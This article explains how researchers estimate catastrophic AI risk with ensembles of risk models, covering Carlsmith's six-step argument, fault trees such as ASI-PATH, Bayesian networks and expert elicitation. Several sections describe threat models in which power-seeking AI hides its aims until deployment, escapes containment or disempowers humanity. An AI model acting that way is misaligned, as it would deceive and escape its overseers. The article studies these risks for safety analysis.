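# Estimating catastrophic AI risk with ensembles of probabilistic models

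## What is an ensemble of risk models?

A risk model is an explicit calculation that links assumptions to the probability or size of a harm. Engineers have built them for nuclear power since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Researchers now build them for artificial intelligence, where the harms range from expensive cyberattacks to human extinction. An ensemble is a collection of risk models, or of the estimates used in them, that a researcher compares or combines because nobody knows which one is right.

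Informed people disagree enough about the risk to make an ensemble worthwhile. Grace and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) asked AI researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

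### What counts as a catastrophe

Two probability estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same event, and estimates of catastrophic AI risk often don't. People in the AI industry like to quote a p(doom), their own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilization.

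*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the possible endpoints. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse may leave people alive but unable to restore a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and has no realistic way of regaining it, though people could remain alive and even prosperous. These endpoints can overlap, but avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others.

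Philosophers often use the broader term "existential catastrophe". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This definition leaves open whether disempowerment would destroy that potential, so Carlsmith makes that claim the last of six premises and gives it its own probability. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks, which start at roughly several million deaths.

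Lawmakers and forecasters tend to prefer a fixed, checkable threshold. California's 2025 law on the largest AI systems (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The survey of 272 experts reported in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* set it far higher, for example at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a civilization-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

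An estimate can change by a factor of ten or more depending on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked the same panel of experts about two levels of harm. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave a lower probability, 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, to an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

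No fixed factor converts one kind of estimate into another. The experts in the MIT survey gave catastrophic outcomes a probability of at least 10% over five years for 18 of 24 types of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute panel put the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2030 at between 0.08% and 1%. The two results may be compatible, but checking would itself require a risk model, to estimate how many $100 billion disasters go on to kill hundreds of millions of people. Estimates are also hard to convert when they cover different periods. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while the survey question that the 1,321 researchers answered had no end date.

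### A probability for something that has never happened

A one-in-six chance that a die lands on four describes how often it would do so over many throws. The probability of human extinction this century can't be measured that way, because the century happens only once. For such cases, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics, in which an expert's probability is a "degree of belief" that new evidence can revise. An expert who puts the risk at 10% is as confident that the catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten without looking.

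Such numbers can change a lot. Carlsmith called an initial estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable" and subjective, and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022, a year later. Carlsmith gave a number anyway because people who care about the future and try to influence it are already betting on it through their actions, whether or not they write down a forecast.

Degrees of belief must still be consistent with one another. If one event is a special case of another, it cannot be more probable. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of researchers a narrower version of their question, about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI systems. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the answers ought to have been lower. Instead, the median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. No individual was inconsistent,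 since each person saw only one version, but the higher median for the narrower question suggests that many answers depended on what the wording brought to mind.

### Parameters and structure

A risk model has two kinds of ingredient. Suppose two safeguards protect the world from an AI catastrophe. A company's oversight of its own systems has a 20% chance of failing, and a government inspectorate has a 30% chance. Assume the failures are independent.

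One modeller thinks of the inspectorate as a backup for the company. In this conjunctive model, catastrophe occurs only if both safeguards fail, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Another modeller thinks the safeguards cover different dangers, with the company keeping its systems from escaping control and the inspectorate keeping criminals from misusing them. In this disjunctive model, either failure is enough to cause catastrophe. The chance that both safeguards hold is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the probability of catastrophe is 44%.

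The 20% and the 30% are parameters, the numbers used in the calculation. The structure is the choice of which events to include and how they combine. Here the modellers agree on every parameter, but their answers differ by a factor of seven because their structures differ. Doubling both parameters in the conjunctive model raises its answer only to 24%.

Real risk models combine steps that are all necessary with alternatives where any one is enough. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cyberattacker who must get into a system and run malicious code there, but can get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. They multiply probabilities along a path where every step is necessary. When any of several independent paths is enough, they multiply the probabilities that each path fails and subtract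 the product from one.

More data helps with parameters more than with structure. Touzet and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in statistical terms, between estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample, and it typically shrinks as the sample grows. Approximation error is the gap between the world and the simplified form of the calculation. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, for example, leaves such a gap however many points one collects. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that modellers make structural choices before estimating any parameters and find them hard to revisit afterwards.

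### Monte Carlo simulation

Nobody knows that the company's oversight will fail with a probability of exactly 20%. Monte Carlo simulation is a way of carrying that doubt through to the answer. With the conjunctive model above it goes like this:

1. Replace each input with a range and say how likely each value in it is. Let the company's failure probability lie anywhere from 10% to 30% and the inspectorate's anywhere from 20% to 40%, with all values in each range equally likely.
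2. Draw one value at random from each range, for instance 14% and 37%.
3. Run the calculation with those values. The result is 5.2%.
4. Record the result and draw again. Values of 27% and 22% give 5.9%; values of 29% and 38% give 11%. Repeat this several thousand times.

The recorded results still average 6%, but they now vary, with nine in ten falling between about 3% and 10%. Each run produces a probability rather than simulating whether the catastrophe happens, so the spread measures only the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs.

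Murray and colleagues follow the same procedure with more realistic ranges. They ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval, fit a smooth curve to each answer, and draw from the curves. They take all the inputs for each run from a single expert. If an optimist puts the two failure probabilities at 10% and 20%, and a pessimist puts them at 30% and 40%, drawing each input separately would often combine the optimist's view of the company with the pessimist's view of the inspectorate, which neither expert believes.

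Running a model more times doesn't change its structure. With these ranges, the conjunctive model always gives at most 12%, and the disjunctive model always gives at least 28%. A modeller who ran only one of them would get a tidy distribution with no sign that the other model existed.

### Three meanings of "ensemble"

The simulation above produces a *parameter ensemble*, which is many runs of one risk model with different input values. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of AI-assisted cybercrime and ran each one this way to get a distribution of expected annual damage for each model.

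A *multi-model ensemble* is a set of risk models with different structures, whose results a researcher compares or combines, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do with simulations. The conjunctive and disjunctive models of the two safeguards would form a very small ensemble. The nine cybercrime models describe different attack scenarios, so each covers only part of cyber risk, and all nine could be right at once. They are therefore not an ensemble in this sense.

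The third meaning is a set of judges who each answer the same question. They may be people or, increasingly, language models. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction-or-disempowerment question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 human researchers, the same band ran from 0% to 70%. The narrower band does not show that the models know more. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If 241 judges have learned from the same texts, they provide far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

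Estimates from a panel of judges also don't show how each judge reached their number. A researcher who answers "5%" may have multiplied the probabilities of six steps or may have relied on a feeling.

### Three ways to average

Pooling means combining several probabilities for one event into a single figure. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The median is the middle estimate when they are sorted. To pool *n* estimates by the geometric mean of odds, one converts each estimate to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

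Take five judges with these estimates:

| Judge | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.0101 |
| B | 2% | 0.0204 |
| C | 5% | 0.0526 |
| D | 20% | 0.25 |
| E | 60% | 1.5 |

The five probabilities add up to 88%, so their arithmetic mean is 17.6%. The median is judge C's 5%. The five odds multiply to about 0.00000407, and the fifth root of that product, 0.0835, is their geometric mean. Dividing 0.0835 by 1.0835 converts these odds to a probability of 7.7%.

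The averages differ in how sensitive they are to extreme answers. If judge A drops from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls only slightly, to 17.4%, and the median stays at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 3.2%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, and an answer of 100% has no finite odds. The researchers' survey contains both, so anyone pooling it with the geometric mean of odds must first drop or adjust those answers.

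The choice of average can reverse a comparison. In Kauk's figures, the median estimate is 10% for the language models and 5% for the human researchers. But the arithmetic mean is 10.2% for the language models and 16.2% for the researchers, whose mean is higher because a minority of them gave very high answers.

### What an ensemble is for

The simplest use of an ensemble is to show a range. For almost all of their nine risk models, Barrett and colleagues found that the distribution of damage widened as they assumed more capable AI, which a single best estimate would not have shown. How much of the range matters depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a regulator enforcing a limit may need cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while someone deciding which defence to fund first may need only rougher figures.

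An ensemble can also show which assumption affects the result most. Within one risk model, a researcher can fix an input and see how much the distribution of answers changes. Barrett and colleagues did this for the factors in their calculations and found that no single one accounted for the uncertainty, so better data on just one of them would not have reduced it much. Jackson and colleagues look at where several risk models disagree to find which structural assumptions matter most. They also argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise confidence. That holds only to the extent that the assumptions differ, since models that share a mistake can agree too.

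Finally, an ensemble can support a decision even when its models give very different estimates of the risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that such models may still rank the available interventions in the same order. Suppose a government can pay to halve the failure probability of either safeguard in the earlier example, at the same cost. In the conjunctive model, either option cuts the risk from 6% to 3%. In the disjunctive model, improving the company's oversight cuts it from 44% to 37%, while improving the inspectorate cuts it to about 32%. Improving the inspectorate is at least as good in both models, so the government can fund it without first deciding whether the risk is 6% or 44%.

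## How is an AI catastrophe divided into steps that can be given probabilities?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, but some of the events that would have to come first are easier to reason about. For example, people can argue from evidence about whether companies would profit from building a certain kind of system. Modellers therefore divide the path to catastrophe into such events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a good place to start because several later projects build on it.

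### Carlsmith's six steps

The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The worry is that an APS system whose objectives differ from what its designers intended will seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

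Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all of which must happen by 2070. The first column of figures below is Carlsmith's, and the other two are calculated from it by multiplication.

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far | Chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
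| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

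Every figure in the first column is conditional. The 40% for disempowerment is the chance that AI disempowers humanity if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought that a world in that position would be in serious trouble but might still recover.

Carlsmith also gives separate reasons for the other figures. He thinks the incentives might be missing mainly because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do the same work without any overall planning. His figure for the difficulty of building safe systems is only 40%, partly because training heavily against visible power-seeking might help a lot. But a system might hide its aims until after deployment, or a company in a race might deploy it despite the warning signs.

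Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step and got estimates from about 1% to about 40%. He later raised his own estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the individual steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Raising either of the two 40% figures to 80% would have been enough to produce that increase.

The 5% is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe it describes. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also leaves out misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power, and people who use AI to seize power for themselves.

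Carlsmith's appendix divides the same argument into three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). These also multiply to about 5%. The match is only weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, since Carlsmith admits to being used to thinking in terms of the original six. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a related list of claims. It includes the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training, which isn't a separate step among Carlsmith's six. Some critics think that long chains of steps push the answer down, whichever steps are chosen, and a later section covers their case.

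### Event trees

An event tree starts from an initial situation and branches wherever events could go more than one way. Each branch has a probability that depends on the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and the probabilities of all the paths add up to 100%.

Carlsmith's argument is a simple event tree in which only one branch continues at each split. The last column of the table lists the points where the sequence can end early. Besides the final figure of 5%, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and an 8.1% chance that it does so without going on to disempower humanity. An insurer or a finance ministry might care more about those two figures than about the 5%.

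In a fuller tree, both branches of a split can lead to disaster. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis by Valentin Jakob Meyer, reproduces a tree that McCaslin and colleagues made for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024. One split is whether a warning shot, meaning an alarming but survivable case of an AI seeking power, happens by 2050. The experts gave this a 54% chance. They put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 23.4% if the warning shot happens and 10.5% if it doesn't. Weighting these figures by the probability of each branch gives 17.5%, close to the 17% that the experts gave when they considered extinction directly. The "no" branch contributes almost five of those percentage points, whereas Carlsmith's calculation counts every "no" as safe.

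### Fault trees and the routes to catastrophe

In a fault tree, the modeller works backwards from the harm, called the "top event", through the combinations of events that could produce it. Logic gates connect the levels of the tree. An AND gate requires every event below it to happen, like the conjunctive model in the previous section, while an OR gate requires only one, like the disjunctive model. The modeller can nest these gates inside each other to any depth.

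Engineers have long used fault trees for nuclear plants. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built one for AI, which they called ASI-PATH. In their scenario, people create a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and a series of ever more intelligent successors ends in a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. The top of the tree looks like this:

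- **Catastrophe** needs both of the following.
  - **A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.** This needs self-improvement of this kind to be possible, somebody to create a seed AI, and containment to fail.
  - **The superintelligence acts unsafely.** This needs human attempts to give it safe goals to fail, the AI not to make its own goals safe, and nothing to deter it.

All six conditions are necessary, so removing any one prevents the catastrophe. The different routes appear lower down, at OR gates. For example, a seed AI could have a novel design or be a computer emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation needs three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital representation, and running the simulation. Preventing any of these steps would block the emulation route but not novel designs.

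Barrett and Baum then add five interventions and draw arrows from each to the events it could affect. Review boards for risky research could act on every route to a seed AI. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff, though not a fast one. Confining an AI, or having other AIs police it, could stop a superintelligence from escaping. Encouraging safety research could make it less likely that the goals are unsafe. The arrows are separate because an intervention may affect some events more than others. Review boards, for instance, might control a large, dedicated project to imitate parts of the brain but have little influence over an AI that emerges from networks already in use.

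Some of the gates are uncertain. Developers might build four kinds of protection into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to correction while it improves, and other measures. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether one kind would be enough or whether all four were necessary, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each protection had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 6% if one were enough and 94% if all four were necessary. They suggest calculating the result for every combination of gates, perhaps with a probability for each combination. The diagram has two such gates, so there are four possible structures, which form a small multi-model ensemble.

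Even a careful modeller can confuse AND gates with OR gates. At one point Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but their next sentence says that both must fail.

ASI-PATH has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that many of the inputs were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. For the model, they also assume that losing control to a superintelligence isn't catastrophic in itself, whereas Carlsmith gives permanent, unintended disempowerment a 95% chance of being an existential catastrophe. Anyone comparing numbers from the two structures would first have to settle this difference in what counts as a catastrophe.

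### MTAIR and the map of disagreements

A fault tree suits people who roughly agree on how a disaster would happen, but AI risk researchers often disagree about this. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the field's "cruxes", the disagreements that lead people to different conclusions. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project greatly expanded the diagram, using a literature review and conversations with experts.

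The map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) begins with analogies and general beliefs about artificial intelligence. It then covers the possible technical paths to high-level machine intelligence and how suddenly capabilities might improve. One part deals with "mesa-optimizers", systems that become optimisers with their own objectives during training. Other parts deal with what safety research could achieve and how humans might lose control, whether through a takeover or more gradually.

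An arrow on the map means that learning about one thing should change the probability of another, though the first need not cause the second. For instance, people disagree about whether advanced AI will act like an agent with goals. The answer affects whether such an AI would try to redesign itself, which affects how fast its abilities could grow and so how much time people would have to respond. Two researchers with very different estimates of the risk can use the map to find where they disagree.

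The team planned to turn this map into a calculation. Experts would supply probabilities and their views on the map's structure, and users could replace any of these with their own. Monte Carlo simulation would then carry the uncertainty in these inputs through to the outcomes. A finished version could have estimated the chance of a particular catastrophe or the value of a line of safety research.

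*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later article by the team, describes a much narrower numerical model. It is an interactive version of Carlsmith's six steps, built with roughly 150 objects in the visual modelling program Analytica. Users set their own probabilities with sliders and can compare them with those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can also add outside views, such as the poor record of past predictions about transformative technology, and choose how much weight to give them. The team wanted to compare several conflicting models in detail, but Carlsmith's was the only detailed one it had at that point. The calculation therefore does not separately represent most of the disagreements on the original map.

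### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a natural way to add probabilities to a map like MTAIR's. It consists of variables, arrows between them, and a table for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it.

The usual teaching example, which *Context and Theoretical Foundations* also uses, has three variables: rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Rain has no parents, so its table is a single number, a 20% chance. The sprinkler depends on rain. It runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The grass depends on both:

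| Rain | Sprinkler | Chance that the grass is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99% |
| Yes | No | 80% |
| No | Yes | 90% |
| No | No | 1% |

The overall chance of wet grass is the sum of the contributions from the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. Rain without the sprinkler, for example, contributes 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 15.8%. The total is 45%.

The network can also be used to reason from effects to causes. Someone who sees wet grass should raise the probability of rain from 20% to 35%. If they then notice that the sprinkler is on, the probability of rain drops below 1%, because the sprinkler explains the wet grass and people rarely run it in the rain. In a network about AI, a serious incident would likewise raise the probability that safety testing is weak, which would change the estimates for everything else that depends on testing.

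Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in a table, so two parents require four rows, three require eight and ten require 1,024. Somebody has to supply a probability for each row, including for combinations of events that nobody has thought about. Modellers keep the tables small by leaving out arrows, and each missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another. Without such claims, a full table of the joint probabilities of 23 yes-or-no variables would need more than eight million numbers.

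### Extracting networks from written arguments

Building a network by hand from a long argument is slow. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that MTAIR's approach took 200 to 400 expert-hours per argument. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to speed this up with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn a text into a Bayesian network.

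AMTAIR first uses a language model to list the variables in a text and which of them influence which. Software then generates a question for every entry in the probability tables, and the language model answers each one from the text or makes an estimate. When Meyer ran AMTAIR on Carlsmith's report, it produced 23 variables connected by 29 arrows, compared with six steps in Carlsmith's original calculation.

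The first stage is more reliable than the second. Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic to do the same job by hand on a different paper about AI risk. The chapter *AMTAIR* reports that they found very similar structures but differed by as much as 30 percentage points on some probabilities. They had little to go on, because a statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" doesn't specify a probability. In the rain example, AMTAIR likewise turned "we usually don't run the sprinkler" into a 1% probability that the sprinkler is on when it rains, though 20% would fit "usually" just as well.

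For well-structured arguments, *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, reports a score of 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well the structure matches a human version. The extracted probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases, but an error of that size would be large for a step whose probability is 5%. Meyer calls the validation preliminary, and a person still has to check the output against the source. The need for checking is clear from the thesis's background chapter, which lists Carlsmith's six probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. These differ from the figures in Carlsmith's report, and they multiply to 6.4% rather than the 5% given beside them.

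Attempts to build networks from documents predate today's language models. *Automated Extraction of Fragments of Bayesian Networks from Textual Sources*, for instance, used text mining. More recent work tests whether language models can reconstruct networks whose correct structure is already known. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a method called PromptBN recovered Asia, a small medical network, without error. On Insurance, which has 52 arrows, it averaged about 36 errors, the best result of any method that used only a language model. Both are textbook networks that may have been in the models' training data. A new argument about AI risk has no known correct network to compare against, and two experts can reasonably draw different networks for it.

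### Dependence, timing and feedback

The structures differ most in how they handle events that influence one another. In the previous section's example, the company's oversight fails 20% of the time and the government inspectorate fails 30% of the time. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail 6% of the time. Suppose there is an even chance of an international race to build AI. In a race, the company's oversight fails 35% of the time and the inspectorate 50% of the time. Without one, they fail 5% and 10% of the time. Each safeguard's overall chance of failing is unchanged, but the chance that both fail rises to 9%.

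A fault tree that multiplies the two safeguards' overall failure probabilities would miss this dependence. A chain like Carlsmith's can capture it, but only if the modeller realises that the inspectorate's chance of failing is 45% once the company's oversight has failed. Even then, the race would not appear in the calculation. A Bayesian network would include the race as a variable with arrows to both safeguards, so other people could dispute it or ask what a treaty to end the race would achieve.

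Conditional probabilities are harder to judge when they depend on more earlier events. The comments on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describe a workshop where researchers had this problem when they tried to estimate Carlsmith's steps. Even if safe systems were hard to build, some developers might have built them, and those systems could help defend against unsafe ones. To estimate the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, the participants had to average over worlds with and without such defenders, worlds that had already had a scare, and worlds where a dangerous system appeared too suddenly for anyone to react. They also found this threshold an awkward intermediate step for a quiet takeover through persuasion and economic pressure.

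Timing is also difficult to represent. Carlsmith's calculation has a single deadline, 2070, and doesn't show whether the danger is greater in the 2030s or the 2060s. A fault tree doesn't include timing unless the modeller adds it. Barrett and Baum note that in ASI-PATH, an early seed AI might improve more slowly, which would make it easier to contain, but it would also leave less time to learn how to give it safe goals. A modeller who changes the date would therefore have to change the probabilities on both sides of the tree. Event trees represent timing better if their splits have dates, like the 2050 warning shot.

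None of the structures handles feedback well. Carlsmith's report describes how a serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on certain systems, which could make the next incident less likely. It also describes how this correction could fail if capabilities grow faster than people can respond. The calculation represents all of this feedback with two probabilities, 65% for a trillion dollars of damage and 40% for disempowerment.

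A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, since its arrows may never lead back to where they started. Modellers usually get around this by copying each variable for every year, so that incidents in 2030 affect the rules in 2031, which affect incidents in 2032. Twenty variables copied every year until 2070 would make a network of about 900. Modellers could save work by using the same probability tables every year, but they would be assuming that governments will react to an incident in 2060 just as they would to one in 2030.

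## Where do the input probabilities come from?

A few inputs are based on data about past events. When Murray and colleagues model a type of cybercrime, they first estimate the risk without AI from threat reports, past cases and the historical frequency of similar attacks. A specialist then reviews the figures. To test one reviewer, the team falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three.

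There is no comparable record of how much AI will add to the risk, let alone of a superintelligence escaping control. Benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, measure what an AI system can do, but not how often criminals will use it or how well their victims will defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues regard expert judgement as partly a stopgap, because tests don't yet measure the inputs to risk models. Until they do, modellers have to get probabilities from people or, more recently, from language models. A structured procedure for doing this is called "elicitation".

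### The IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question separately, learn how the others answered, and then answer again. IDEA is a modified version named after its four steps. Murray and colleagues run it like this:

1. Investigate. Each expert reads background material, such as incident reports and past frequencies, and answers alone. A typical question names a benchmark task and asks: if this is the hardest task that a language model can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a certain kind of malware?
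2. Discuss. The experts go through their first answers together. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, question them about their reasons.
3. Estimate. Each expert answers again and may keep or revise the first answer.
4. Aggregate. The modellers pool the second set of answers. A later section compares the ways of doing this.

The experts first answer alone, so a confident speaker can't influence the others' initial estimates. Discussing the answers afterwards still helps, since two experts may disagree only because they read the question differently.

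The experts answer each question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the modellers join the answers into a curve. When a new AI system comes out, the modellers can look up its benchmark score and read a probability off the curve without asking the experts again.

Under IDEA, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. This routine is meant to reduce overconfidence. In the earlier example, an expert might estimate that the company's oversight fails between 10% and 40% of the time, with a best guess of 20% and 80% confidence in that range. The modellers then fit a smooth curve that peaks at 20% and has 80% of its area between 10% and 40%. This curve is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over probabilities, and it describes the expert's uncertainty about the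 failure rate.

Some inputs are quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks per year. For these, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If *a* is 2, *m* is 5 and *b* is 20, the average is 7, which is above the most likely value because the true value could be further above 5 than below it.

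All this is slow. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from the few people who understand both AI and the field in question. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite a study of five American nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts over several years.

The procedure doesn't guarantee agreement either. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for a model of ransomware attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more about the effects of very capable AI than about those of weaker systems.

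### Cooke's method

Some experts know their subject well but are bad at judging how unsure they should be. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives less weight to such people. Before the real questions, each expert answers a set of calibration questions to which the analyst already knows the answers. For each one, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

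If an expert judges uncertainty perfectly, about one true answer in twenty will fall below the low value and one in twenty above the high value. The other eighteen will split evenly around the middle. Here are two invented experts with 20 calibration questions each:

| Where the true answer fell | Ideal | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 5 |
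| Between middle and high | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Half of the true answers fell outside expert B's ranges, when only a tenth should have. To score each expert, the analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers in each row and *p* is the ideal share. The result is 1.8 for expert A and 20.4 for expert B. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.62 for A and 0.0001 for B.

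An expert could do well on this test by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a separate information score rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight. Information scores usually differ by much less than calibration scores, so expert B's narrow ranges would not make up for their poor calibration.

The weights don't always change the result much. Lorenz and Fritz compared their results with a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the median with Cooke's weights was close to the median with equal weights.

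The method is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe because the calibration questions should resemble the question being estimated. An analyst can test ice specialists on measurements of ice, but there is no comparable record of past losses of control to AI. Forecasts of AI progress over the next year could substitute, although someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be a poor judge of extinction risk. The choice of test would also affect whose estimates get the most weight. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts had.

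### Asking for the outcome or for the steps

A modeller can ask an expert for the probability of the final catastrophe or of each step towards it. Murray and colleagues see advantages in both. Questions about single steps are easier to think about, and the answers show which step matters most. But an expert who is asked a broader question, such as whether a government's hackers will get into a network, can draw on a general sense of how often such hackers succeed, including by methods that nobody listed. If the modeller splits that question into specific methods, some will be missing. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer the separate parts, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, or when there are data on the step as a whole but not on its parts.

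Carlsmith's report has attracted the most step-by-step estimates. Ten reviewers supplied their own probabilities, and none significantly changed the six-step structure. Their reviews show how far informed readers disagree about the parameters, but provide almost no evidence about whether six other steps would have been better.

In 2022, a health economist entering an essay contest on AI risk asked 42 people interested in the subject a similar set of questions. Fourteen described themselves as experts, some only marginally. Respondents estimated the overall risk as well as the probability of each step, and multiplying the step probabilities gave roughly the same figure as the direct estimates. This is mildly reassuring, though each respondent answered both kinds of question and could have adjusted the answers to match.

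The experts and the non-experts gave similar answers to most of the questions, but they disagreed about whether humanity could still stop a misaligned AI that had already gained significant resources. The non-experts put the chance of success at about 50%, while the experts put it at 25%. This disagreement accounted for almost all of the difference between the groups' overall estimates. A survey that asked only for the overall estimate would have shown that the experts were more worried, but not why.

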